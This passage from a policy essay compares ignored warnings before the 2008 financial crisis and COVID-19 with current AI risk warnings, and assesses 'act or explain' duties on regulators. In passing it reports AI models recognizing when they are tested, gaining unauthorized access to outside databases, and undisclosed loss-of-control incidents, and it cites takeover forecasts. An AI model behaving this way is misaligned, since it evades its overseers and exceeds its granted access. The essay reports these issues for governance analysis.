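Naked Capitalism's *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree* (2007) reproduces a story from Britain's Telegraph that presented the BIS report as a warning about a dangerous credit bubble, while a bank supervisor looking for reassurance could have quoted the report's chapter on banks.

White says the crisis did not surprise him, but the central role of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, did. He also says the "big one" is still to come. Because he gives no date, events can hardly prove this warning wrong, and officials can't use it to decide when to act. His advice depends less on timing, since a central bank could slightly restrain every boom without knowing which one would end in disaster. However, this would also slow growth in booms that would have ended harmlessly.

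#### The FBI on mortgage fraud

Chris Swecker, who led the FBI's criminal investigations, told reporters in September 2004 that mortgage fraud had "the potential to be an epidemic", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI saw threat of loan crisis*. He thought the FBI could prevent a problem as large as the savings and loan crisis, a wave of American bank failures in the 1980s and early 1990s.

A few weeks later, Swecker testified to a House subcommittee on housing (*Statement of Chris Swecker*, 2004). He called the fraud "pervasive and growing" and said that industry insiders had been involved in 80 percent of reported losses. If the fraud became systemic, he said, it would put financial institutions at risk and hurt the stock market. But no one knew its true scale, because a large part of the mortgage industry did not have to report it. Many lenders and brokers filed nothing, unlike banks,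 which filed suspicious activity reports.

He asked for a mandatory reporting system and legal protection for companies that used it. No rule required the subcommittee to answer him, but the FBI already had the power to investigate the crimes it was warning about.

According to the Los Angeles Times, FBI investigators asked for more resources as mortgage fraud grew but ended up with less, because the bureau was moving agents to counterterrorism after the September 11 attacks. About 100 agents were working on mortgage fraud in 2007, compared with about 1,000 on banking fraud during the savings and loan crisis. The FBI tried to alert mortgage companies, but they were still making money. "Nobody wanted to listen," said Sharon Ormsby, who led the bureau's financial crimes section. Even after the crisis, when Congress had given the FBI money specifically to fight mortgage fraud, its criminal division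 ranked the crime as the lowest threat in its lowest category.

More agents might have caught more criminals without preventing the crisis. Swecker was mainly describing people who deceived lenders, and treated abusive lending as a separate problem. Cynthia Monaco, a former federal prosecutor, told the newspaper it was far from clear that outright fraud had caused the damage. A lender could legally make a reckless loan to an honest borrower, and an investor could legally buy it.

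### The inquiries into the financial crisis

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain the financial crisis. In its 2011 report, the commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that people in finance and government had "ignored or discounted" the warning signs. Its main example was the Federal Reserve, which it called the one entity empowered to set prudent standards for mortgage lending. More generally, it found that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it".

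A 1994 law required the Fed to prohibit mortgage practices that it found unfair or deceptive. This duty began only once the Fed made such a finding, and the law set no deadline for examining mortgage practices. The Fed did not issue broad lending rules under this authority until July 2008.

The commission gave several reasons for the inaction. Many officials believed that markets would correct themselves and that financial companies could police their own risks. The industry also spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. Senior officials debated whether house prices had risen too far but did not recognize that a fall could threaten the entire financial system. In the summer of 2007, the Fed chairman and the Treasury secretary were still assuring the public that the trouble in risky mortgages would be contained.

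Some of the clearest warnings stayed inside the companies. emptywheel's *Working Thread on FCIC Report* (2011) quotes the commission's finding that executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognized in September 2004 that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences" but kept lending.

The commission's six Democrats endorsed the report and its four Republicans dissented, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. Three of the Republicans, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, identified ten essential causes of the crisis in a joint dissent, *Dissenting Statement* (2011). They rejected as too simplistic both the view that too little regulation caused the crisis and the view that too much did, and they described the majority's report as "more an account of bad events than a focused explanation".

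The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed government housing policy. In *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), he argued that the commission had produced a narrative instead of a coherent explanation of what caused the crisis.

How much a response to the warnings could have achieved depends on who is right in this dispute. If the majority is right, strict mortgage standards in 2005 might have prevented most of the damage. The joint dissenters pointed out that housing bubbles and bank failures also occurred in countries with different regulators, which suggests the Fed could have acted on every warning it received and still faced a serious crisis. If Wallison is right, officials who followed Rajan's advice about managers' pay would have been working on the wrong problem. The majority shows convincingly that regulators left powers unused, but it is harder to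 establish that using them would have avoided the crisis.

#### Why the IMF missed it

The IMF is supposed to warn its members about economic dangers. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined how well the IMF did this from 2004 to 2007. The office works at arm's length from the IMF's management. Its newsletter, *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011), summarized the finding as a failure to give members adequate warning. The IMF's main message in those years had been overconfident about the soundness of the financial system.

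As late as the summer of 2008, the IMF's management believed that the United States had avoided a hard landing. Evaluators blamed "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture" and a general belief that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely, as quoted in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011). According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the IMF's views on the United States closely matched the Fed's even after the housing market was clearly under strain.

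Rajan ran the IMF's research department for part of this period, but the IMF still did not make his warning, one of the best known, central to its advice. Requiring governments to respond to the IMF would not have helped much, since it was mostly telling them what they already thought.

In a written response to the evaluation, the IMF's staff listed changes made since the crisis, including a regular Early Warning Exercise, reports on how trouble in one large economy could spread to others, and mandatory stability assessments for countries with major financial centers (IMF, 2011). The United States had not completed one of these assessments before the crisis. Countries could still reject the advice from the mandatory assessments. The United States and the European Union also created councils to watch for risks to the whole financial system.

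### Warnings about a pandemic

#### Three warnings in 2019

In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published *A World at Risk*, which warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had convened the Board, a group of health experts and political figures. It addressed its demands to heads of government, international organizations and donors, and set out the progress it wanted by September 2020. The Board could report on whether they had complied but had no power to compel them.

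The report described the right kind of disease only a few months before COVID-19 appeared, which was partly luck. The Board had no information about the coming virus and was drawing on the 1918 influenza pandemic and decades of later outbreaks. The Board would have been equally right to issue the warning in 2009 or 2015, when other experts were saying much the same.

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks. The average score was about 40 out of 100, and the United States scored highest, with 83.5. The Index concluded that no country was fully prepared.

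President Donald Trump held up the ranking at a press conference in February 2020 as evidence that the United States was ready. More than a million Americans later died of COVID-19, a higher death rate than in most other rich countries. The Index mostly measured resources such as laboratories, plans and trained staff. These are worth having, but they are weak evidence of whether leaders will use them quickly or the public will cooperate. Ranking countries also made it easy to mistake a general warning for praise of the top-ranked country.

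The third warning came from the US government itself. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion with other federal agencies, a dozen states, hospitals and private companies. In the scenario, a new influenza began in China, infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000.

Participants were confused about which federal agency was in charge. The exercises also showed that there was not enough money for a response and too few domestic factories to replace protective equipment and other supplies. The department recorded these problems in a draft report in October, and the public learned of them in March 2020, when The New York Times obtained the report.

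Crimson Contagion was the most useful of the three warnings to officials because it identified specific gaps in their own organization. But no law set a deadline for fixing those gaps or required the department to tell the public if it didn't fix them. In February 2020 the vice president replaced the health secretary as head of the federal response, and in March the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over coordinating operations. Settling these roles in advance would probably have saved time, but it would not have prevented every problem. The exercise involved influenza, so it could not have revealed that the government's first coronavirus test kits would be faulty.

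#### The emergency declaration of January 30, 2020

By early 2020, the warnings concerned an actual disease. The International Health Regulations, treaty-like rules that bind 196 countries and territories, allow WHO's director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did so on January 30, when fewer than 100 people outside China were known to have the virus.

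The declaration had a legally defined sender, criteria and procedure, which almost no AI warning has. But its recipients had only weak duties. A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding advice. Countries were still required to notify WHO of dangerous outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them and to maintain abilities such as disease surveillance.

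The regulations also demanded more justification for a strong response than for a weak one. A country that went beyond WHO's recommendations in a way that significantly interfered with international travel or trade had to inform WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons, while a country that did nothing after the declaration did not have to give a comparable explanation. The drafters wanted to protect countries that report outbreaks from needless border closures, since fear of closures discourages reporting.

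In 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up by WHO at its member states' request, called February 2020 a "lost month" because most countries waited to see what would happen instead of preparing to contain the virus. The Panel also thought WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier. Many governments reacted more strongly on March 11, when WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus called the outbreak a pandemic, than they had to the emergency declaration, although the word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the International Health Regulations at the time.

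Some countries, such as South Korea and Vietnam, used the time well by moving early to test people or trace their contacts. Every country received the same warning from the declaration and was free to ignore it, so differences in their responses had other causes, including recent experience of other outbreaks.

### Changes to international health rules

In 2024, countries amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and to require each country to designate an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) credits the amendments with strengthening the detection of health threats and improving access to money and medical supplies. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. WHO's temporary recommendations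 remain non-binding.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. The agreement does not yet bind any country, although WHO describes it as legally binding. WHO (2026) explained in May that countries can sign and ratify it only after they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs developed from them.

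Negotiators missed their original deadline that month. All member states supported continuing the talks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'*. On November 13, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported that countries aimed to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027.

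The dispute is mainly between richer and poorer countries. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries want scientists to have fast, open access to data on new pathogens, while many poorer ones want guarantees of vaccines and drugs in return. Despite the headline, no country can sign the agreement yet. Wealthy countries have accepted that 20 percent of vaccines made in a pandemic emergency would go to WHO, but they oppose making data access conditional on such a promise. The United States has left WHO and is not taking part.

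Even if it enters into force, the agreement would not create a general duty to act on WHO's warnings. Under its text, WHO cannot order a country to close its borders, impose a lockdown or require vaccinations. After the pandemic, governments were willing to negotiate about sharing information and medicines, but much less willing to give up control over their own responses.

### How AI warnings compare

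The table shows how far each of these earlier warnings got through the five steps from receipt to accountability.

| Warning | Binding duty on recipients to respond | Response before the crisis or during its early weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan, 2005 | None | Answered in public by a Fed governor |
| BIS, 1990s to 2007 | None | Discussed and disputed by central bankers |
| FBI, 2004 | None | Limited action by the FBI with few agents |
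| *A World at Risk*, 2019 | None | Pandemic began before the Board's target date |
| Global Health Security Index, 2019 | None | Cited by the US president as reassurance |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | No legal deadline for fixing the gaps | Assessed in a draft report |
| WHO declaration, 2020 | None to follow WHO's advice, but countries had to explain some stricter measures | Early action by some countries, delay by most |

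The years 2008 and 2020 are famous because the warnings came true, which limits what they can teach about AI warnings. In 1976, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic after a soldier died of swine flu. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and officials stopped the program after reports linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. A fair test of whether institutions should act on warnings would have to include cases like this one, because the two disasters can show how a sound warning fails to produce action but not how often warnings are sound.

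#### Specificity

The best AI test results are more specific than any warning Rajan or the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board could give. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's report on GPT-6.2 Astra named the model, the ability and the cost of an attack. The closest earlier equivalent is Crimson Contagion, which was also a simulation that exposed particular weaknesses. Its findings, like the institute's, depended on how realistic the scenario was.

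Warnings of human extinction from AI are much less specific. Financial panics and epidemics have happened many times, so experts in 2005 and 2019 could point to earlier cases and explain how the damage spread. No one can do that for an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone. Rajan also explained each step by which managers' pay could lead to a crisis, so other economists could challenge individual steps. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of extinction risk without such reasoning, so a skeptical official has less to examine.

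#### Timing

Rajan spoke about three years before Lehman Brothers failed, and the BIS had been worried for more than a decade. WHO gave governments a few weeks' notice. No one named a date for either disaster. It is easy to put off acting on warnings like the BIS's because another year of calm seems to count against them, although Rajan pointed out that a quiet period is little evidence about rare, severe risks.

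Some AI warnings are more precise about time. Dario Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet covered the following year at most. If no such takeover has happened by September 2027, readers can reasonably trust his forecasts less, unless someone has taken steps that prevented it.

AI also leaves less time for inquiry and reform after a crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported more than two years after Lehman's failure, and the Pandemic Agreement is still unfinished more than six years after WHO's emergency declaration. After delays like these, a rule based on an inquiry into one generation of AI might apply mostly to systems that companies no longer use.

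#### Addressees

Rajan and White directly warned the officials who could have acted. Their experience suggests that warning the right people is not enough if those people have a well-developed reason to disagree. The Fed had a theory of why modern finance was safe, and Rajan's evidence could not refute it before the crisis.

Many AI warnings are addressed to a less suitable body, or to no one. Appeals to "governments" let each government wait for the others to act, much as *A World at Risk* did. The EU's qualified alert is better designed in this respect than any of the earlier warnings, because a named office must evaluate it.

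The people receiving AI warnings also have less settled views than the Fed did in 2005. That could make them easier to persuade, but also more dependent on AI companies. The IMF's failure shows that an adviser can absorb the assumptions of the institutions it is supposed to question.

#### Existing regulators

The greatest difference from AI is that regulators already oversaw banks and public agencies already handled epidemics. American bank supervisors could demand records and restrict risky practices, and national health agencies could trace infections and prepare hospitals. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier AI development, and the EU's AI Office has only recently gained its enforcement powers.

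Having a regulator did not guarantee action in either earlier case. The crisis commission found that supervisors kept rating banks as safe and sound as their problems grew. AI evaluators with the same legal access as those supervisors could also come to accept a company's view of its own risks. The FBI had the power to act but assigned its agents to other work. A state attorney general with many other cases could do the same with AI.

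Established agencies became much more useful once leaders decided to act. Central banks could lend to the financial system within days, and health regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year. After a serious AI incident, governments might first have to create some of the powers they need. Existing powers such as export controls could help, but no one has built a full system of supervision around them.

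#### Who profits from delay

Lenders, mortgage brokers and investment banks earned fees as long as the housing boom continued, which helps explain why mortgage companies did not welcome the FBI's warning and why the industry lobbied against tighter rules. Few companies gained from a slow response to COVID-19. Politicians had a different reason to wait, because the cost of preparing is immediate and visible, while voters seldom reward a leader for an epidemic that did not happen.

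AI is closer to the financial case than to the pandemic one. The investment managers Rajan described made the same investments as their peers because holding back meant falling behind, and AI developers are under the same pressure.

Unlike mortgage lenders, frontier developers publish many of the warnings themselves. Countrywide's executives discussed catastrophe privately, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have described dangerous abilities in public documents. Publication gives governments information that bank regulators lacked, but it also gives skeptics a reason to dismiss the danger as marketing. That objection could not have applied to Countrywide's private assessment of its loans.

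The FBI may be the closest precedent for a developer that warns about its own models, because it too could act on the danger it described, though its priorities and budget determined how much it did. For AI developers, the competing priority is the business, although Anthropic's delay of its next model shows that they sometimes accept a commercial cost. White argues that finance became more reckless because central banks repeatedly rescued the people who had caused earlier crises. He wants those responsible for a bust to pay for it, which resembles Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's refusal to shield AI companies from lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits deters a company only if it expects to be sued and can afford to pay for the damage it might cause. Lehman's shareholders lost nearly everything in 2008, but their losses were a tiny fraction of what the crisis cost everyone else.

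## Whether a duty to respond leads to action

Most of the warnings before 2008 and 2020 reached people who had no obligation to answer them. An obligation might have helped, but other explanations fit the same events. After the financial crisis, Europe and the United States each created a body to warn about risks to the whole financial system, and required the authorities it advises to act or explain why not. The two bodies' records provide a rough test of these explanations.

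### Four explanations for ignored warnings

The simplest explanation is that nobody had to respond. Officials have more work than time, so they put off whatever the law lets them put off, and when a warning goes to ten agencies, each can assume that another is handling it. The health department that ran Crimson Contagion knew about its gaps but had no legal deadline for closing them. *European Systemic Risk Board* (Joyez, Massengo and colleagues, 2026), an article for the French central bank, describes a similar gap in finance. Before 2008, regulators mostly supervised firms one at a time and paid too little attention to system-wide risks. A supervisor could oversee each firm well without being responsible for what all the banks were doing together.

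Other people think that someone was usually in charge but lacked the power, the will or the belief to act. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission emphasized will, finding that regulators had ample power and chose not to use it. William White's account of the Federal Reserve mainly emphasizes belief, as officials there heard his warnings and disagreed. After the crisis, the Systemic Risk Council (2012), a private group of former officials and financial experts, still regretted "the unwillingness of a majority" of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to seek public comment on a reform that the SEC's own chair wanted. If this explanation is right, institutions with a duty to respond to warnings will mostly explain why they are not acting.

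A more optimistic view is that many bodies with general powers respond well enough without one agency being made responsible for warnings. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested, argue that existing regulators could address many of the risks that incident reports uncover, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. With several independent agencies, one may take up a warning that another misses. A single responsible agency can run short of money or grow too close to the industry, and the others then have an excuse to stay out. In its suit over the Hugging Face breach, California used a general law against conduct that a specific one did not cover. Bommasani and colleagues hold only a moderate version of this view, since they also want the state to look for gaps where it needs new authority.

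Finally, the evidence may have been too uncertain to justify a duty. Most alarming predictions do not come true, and an agency that must respond to all of them has less time for the dangers it can confirm. Waiting can also be sensible when officials expect to learn more soon. SIFMA (2013), an American securities industry association, made a similar argument against new rules for money market funds, saying that the case for a formal recommendation "has not been demonstrated". SIFMA's members had a commercial interest in the outcome, but regulators have to show that a danger is real before they restrict a lawful business.

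### The evidence dilemma

For AI, the argument from uncertainty takes the form of the evidence dilemma, described in both Singer and colleagues' Carnegie study of SB 53 and the International AI Safety Report. A rule written too early may address the wrong danger, and it can last because companies organize around it and agencies hire people to enforce it. But if a government waits for better evidence, that evidence may come from a disaster.

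SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, and Singer and colleagues don't think lawmakers should stop there. They note that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. Each case strengthens the evidence for a rule, but also shows that harm can occur while lawmakers wait for that evidence.

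Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should draw on predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed damage, which is a useful answer to people who would wait for proof of harm. They also warn that early decisions about governing a technology tend to persist. This is a reason for caution about new rules, but also about leaving companies to set the terms.

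The dilemma applies much more to a duty to act than to a duty to respond. Requiring an official to explain why the government is waiting does not commit anyone to a bad policy. The explanation takes staff time, and an agency that has publicly defended inaction may be slower to change its mind, but these drawbacks are small compared with the harm of a mistaken ban.

### Europe's "act or explain" rule

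The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), created in 2010, brings together central banks and financial supervisors from across the EU. Its founding law, Regulation 1092/2010, requires it to issue a warning when it identifies a significant risk to financial stability and, where appropriate, to recommend a remedy with a timetable.

Under Article 17, the recipient of a recommendation must tell the ESRB and the main EU institutions what it has done and "substantiate any inaction". If the ESRB finds the reasons inadequate, it informs the recipient, the European Parliament, the EU's Council of ministers and the relevant supervisors. When the recommendation is public, Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding. Articles 16 to 18 provide for no fines and don't let the ESRB impose the remedy itself.

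The duty to respond covers the ESRB's recommendations but not its warnings, so a government that receives only a warning does not have to reply. The ESRB also decides case by case whether to publish each warning or recommendation, so the public record may be incomplete.

#### How the ESRB grades replies

Teams drawn from the ESRB's member institutions score each reply from 0 to 1, and no one assesses their own institution. Full compliance earns a 1, but so does a refusal with good enough reasons. This is fair because the rule permits either, but it means a high score does not always indicate action. The NTSB's "acceptable" ratings have the same weakness.

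The table combines the ESRB's own reports with two summaries by the law firm A&O Shearman. The 2024 summary, *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation*, covers capital buffers, and the 2026 summary, *ESRB compliance report on collection and information-exchange for macroprudential purposes*, covers bank branches.

| Recommendation | Who had to act or explain | Published assessment |
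|---|---|---|
| Setting the extra capital that banks build up in booms (2014) | National authorities and the European Central Bank | 2024: all fully or largely compliant |
| Housing risks (2019) | Authorities in six countries | 2023: three countries fully compliant, two largely, one partially |
| Sharing information about banks' foreign branches (2019) | European Central Bank, European Commission and European Banking Authority | 2026: high compliance |
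| Money market funds (2021) | European Commission | 2025: materially non-compliant |
| Obstacles to coordination in a cyber crisis (2021) | The three EU financial supervisory authorities | 2026: largely compliant |

The recommendations with the best results tended to involve things that financial authorities do anyway, such as setting a capital requirement or sharing data. In the cyber recommendation, the ESRB asked the supervisors only to list and analyze whatever might stop them from working together in a major incident. They delivered their analysis on time and the ESRB graded them "largely compliant", but its *Summary Compliance report* (2026) calls the analysis "rather theoretical in nature". The supervisors had held few exercises and had little practical experience to draw on. Supervisors can comply with a duty of this kind and still not know whether their arrangements would work in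 a real attack.

#### Housing

The ESRB's work on housing is especially informative because it first issued warnings that required no reply and later issued recommendations that did. In 2016 it warned eight countries about risks such as heavy household debt and overpriced homes. Although none of them had to reply, the ESRB (2019) later found that they had introduced various measures, including limits on mortgage borrowing and tougher capital requirements for banks. Austria gave its authorities new powers over mortgage lending in 2017, but they then chose to use non-binding guidance.

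The vulnerabilities persisted in most of the eight countries, so in 2019 the ESRB sent recommendations to six of them: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. It sent only warnings to another five countries. In *EU watchdog sounds alarm bell on housing market in 11 countries*, Canepa (2019) described these warnings as "an earlier stage of intervention".

By late 2022, the six countries with recommendations had acted on 13 of the ESRB's 18 specific requests, according to its *Compliance report* (2023). They had taken no action on four, and the ESRB accepted the reasons for two of those. It could not assess the remaining request, which depended on a legal change that had not happened. This was the third round of assessment, and most countries had improved their grades since the second. Repeated questions from the ESRB may have kept officials working on the problem,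 though the officials might have made the same progress with time alone.

The same report found that housing vulnerabilities were still elevated in all six countries, and that house prices had kept rising in most of them until 2022. The ESRB interpreted the later reversal of some trends as the risks materializing rather than as a success.

Compliance grades also did not closely match the remaining risk. An ESRB review in early 2022 found that vulnerabilities were still high in five of the 11 countries that had received recommendations or warnings in 2019, according to a summary on the economics blog The Unassuming Economist (2022). The five included Luxembourg and Sweden, which both later received the top compliance grade, but not Belgium, whose grade was lower. One reason for the mismatch, which the ESRB's assessors acknowledged, is that they graded structural reforms, such as changes to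 the mortgage market, by whether a country was moving in the right direction, not by whether its reforms were sufficient.

#### Money market funds

The European Commission's response on money market funds is an example of the recipient disagreeing. These funds take in cash that investors may need at short notice and lend it for short periods. Some keep their share price stable, so investors think of them as similar to bank deposits. If losses threaten, investors who withdraw early can get the full price while those who stay bear the losses, so everyone has a reason to withdraw early.

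In December 2021 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) recommended four sets of changes to EU law on money market funds. The most contested would have required the funds to let their share prices fluctuate and to hold more assets they could quickly turn into cash. The European Commission replied on December 20, 2023, within its reporting deadline. In an earlier review, quoted by the law firm William Fry, it had concluded that the existing rules had "successfully passed the test" of recent market stress.

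The Commission implemented one of the four sets of changes, the one on making investors bear the costs of their own withdrawals. The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2025) judged the Commission's reasons for rejecting the other three inadequate and gave the Commission an overall score of 0.187 out of 1. The Commission had objected that fluctuating prices would remove the deposit-like features that investors valued. The ESRB's assessors replied that those features were the problem because they gave investors a false sense of safety.

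The Commission had a stronger point when it warned that a whole category of funds might disappear. The assessors agreed that investors would find the funds less attractive, but pointed to the United States, where similar funds survived a switch to fluctuating prices even though many investors left.

In January 2026 the European Parliament joined the ESRB in calling for reform. The European Commission replied in May, in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), that most funds already held more liquid assets than the rules required and that it was "exploring ways" to make sure all of them did. More than four years after the ESRB's recommendation, the Commission had answered both bodies but had not proposed most of the changes.

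The duty still led to a public record of the Commission's reasons and the ESRB's objections to each. The public knows far less about why governments have not acted on the international AI reports. A future Commission would find much of the argument already set out.

### Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act

The American counterpart is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. Congress created it in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 120 of the act lets the Council recommend that an agency set stricter standards for a risky financial activity it regulates.

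Reed Smith's *FSOC and Money Market Fund Reform* (2012) sets out the process. The Council must consult the agency, ask for public comment and take into account the cost to long-term economic growth. Once the Council issues a final recommendation, the agency must either explain its refusal in writing within 90 days or, in the words of a Council release quoted by Crane Data, "impose the recommended standards, or similar standards that the Council deems acceptable". The Council then reports to Congress on whether the agency complied.

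The Council decides whether a substitute measure is good enough, so this rule looks stronger than the European one. But the agency can still refuse, and it doesn't have to answer until the Council has completed all the earlier steps.

#### The 2012 proposal

The Council first used section 120 on money market funds. In August 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a plan to reform them because three of the five commissioners would not support it. In late September Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner urged the Council to step in. The Council published three options for reform 47 days later, according to Morgan Lewis' *FSOC Turns Up the Heat on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012) reported that the Council's vote was unanimous. Schapiro was a member, so she was in effect asking her own agency to do what most of its commissioners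 had refused to support.

The fund industry contested the process as well as the policy. *FSOC Does Not Have the Authority to Make Recommendations* (2013), from the industry's trade association, ICI, argued that the Council had not met the legal conditions for using section 120 and should withdraw the proposal. Congress had included those conditions to prevent arbitrary use of the power, but they also let opponents challenge the warning before anyone had a duty to answer it.

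A majority at the SEC still seemed remote. Schapiro had resigned in November, and only one of the remaining commissioners publicly supported the original plan, although another appeared to have softened, according to American Banker's *FSOC's Risky Push for Money Market Fund Reform*. Two lawyers, Donald Lamson and Sylvia Favretto, predicted that critics would call the Council's authority "either toothless or too harsh", depending on how the SEC reacted, as quoted in American Banker's *How Will SEC React to FSOC Recommendations for Money-Market Fund Reform?*

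The Council never made the recommendation final, so the SEC never had to comply or explain. Under a new chair, the SEC adopted its own rules in 2014, which required some funds for institutional investors to start letting their share prices fluctuate by October 2016. Fluctuating prices had been one of the Council's three options. The 2012 proposal appears to be the only time the Council has used section 120. If so, no American regulator has had to write the explanation that the section requires.

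Section 120 may have prompted the SEC to act, since the SEC did so after the Oversight Council had publicly proposed a recommendation. The Systemic Risk Council had also pointed to a harsher alternative, in which the Oversight Council would designate some of the funds' activities as systemically important and the SEC would have to regulate them more strictly. Regulators may be more willing to act when another body could take the decision away from them. But the SEC had also changed its chair and a commissioner's doubts seem to have eased, either of which might have been enough to explain the SEC's action.

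The 2014 rules did not remove the risk. When they took effect, investors moved large sums into government debt funds, which did not have to let their share prices fluctuate. After market stress early in the COVID-19 pandemic revealed further weaknesses, the United States began to require funds to hold much more in liquid assets.

### Why the records can't settle the cause

The two systems provide good evidence on whether institutions reply, but mixed evidence on whether they act. Recipients of the ESRB's published recommendations generally reply, even when they intend to refuse. Countries acted on most of the housing requests, but the European Commission rejected most of the changes to money market funds, and the SEC acted before its duty to respond had begun. Neither system's record shows that a duty to respond prevented a crisis. Even a long period without one would be weak evidence that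 it had, because severe crises are rare and regulators changed many other rules after 2008.

It is also hard to tell how much of the action resulted from the duty. Frank Dierick, writing for the Belgian Financial Forum, reported a "very high compliance rate" with the ESRB's warnings and recommendations. He credited the act-or-explain rule, the ESRB's membership and its ability to publish them. Central banks and supervisors help write recommendations that they or their colleagues will receive, so they may ask mostly for things they are already willing to do. But shared membership does not guarantee agreement, since the European Commission also has a seat on the ESRB's steering committee.

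Governments choose which warnings an institution must respond to. Legislators who require a reply to warnings about banks probably already take those warnings seriously, and have usually just lived through a crisis. The same concern could lead them both to create the duty and to act on the warnings, even if the duty itself had little effect.

A duty to respond can also look less effective than it is when it is applied to harder cases. In early 2022, housing vulnerabilities were still high in four of the six countries that had received ESRB recommendations, but in only one of the five that had received warnings alone. The ESRB had sent the recommendations to countries whose problems had already outlasted an earlier warning, so the difference doesn't show that recommendations make housing riskier. The US transport department's lower score on NTSB recommendations may have a similar cause.

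A fairer test would compare similar warnings that differed only in whether someone had to reply. Legislators could have set up this test by imposing the duty on some agencies before others, but neither the EU nor the United States did so. The records still show that a duty to respond is not always necessary, because eight countries took measures after the ESRB's 2016 warnings although they were free to ignore them. The Commission's refusal also shows that a duty to explain does not guarantee action, even when an expert body rejects the explanation and a parliament supports the experts.

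### Which explanation fits AI warnings

#### Scientific reports

The lack of a duty to respond best explains why governments have been silent about the international scientific reports. These reports are careful about uncertainty, and some of their main findings are not in serious doubt, such as that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A ministry could say whether it accepts that finding without adopting any policy, so the evidence dilemma is a poor reason for not replying.

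Silence and inaction may have different causes, though. If the US government had to answer the reports, it would probably defend its opposition to international regulation in writing, much as the Commission defended its position on money market funds. Outsiders would learn which findings the government disputed, but its policy might stay the same.

#### Statements by researchers

Uncertainty explains more of the response to individual researchers, at least when they predict human extinction. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate without reasoning that an official could check, and Britain's AI minister doubted the existential threat for a similar reason. A general duty to answer such predictions would also be easy to abuse, since anyone can post a prediction.

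People who warn about AI risk often report facts as well as forecasts. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence describes the company's present situation, and an investigator with access could check it. Officials who dismiss the forecasts as speculative have not answered this factual claim, and no public body is required to find out whether it is true.

#### Developers' and testers' findings

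Uncertainty is a weak explanation for inaction on cyberattacks, because testers can say which model broke into which kind of network and at what cost. The test conditions limit what can be concluded from the results, but the results do show that models can carry out such attacks. The larger problem is that the bodies that examine the evidence are mostly not the ones that could act on it. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed OpenAI's "Critical" rating but cannot restrict a model, and no minister has to reply to its results. Section 120 was meant to address this kind of gap between the Council and the SEC. Its history suggests that a duty to respond works poorly if it starts only after a long procedure, since a model may have been on sale for months by then.

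Uncertainty better explains the lack of response to warnings about hidden misalignment and faster AI research, but the developers are partly responsible for that uncertainty. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic's research speed. A company that controls the evidence can't fairly cite the public's lack of it as a reason for no one to respond. Within the companies, power, will and belief explain more than uncertainty does. Developers can pause a model and usually know enough to judge it, so their response depends heavily on whether they are willing to lose ground to competitors.

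#### Incident reports

General powers worked tolerably well for the most visible incident. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission pursued OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach even though no rule clearly required them to act. But officials can use these powers only for incidents they learn about, which offers little reassurance about the loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

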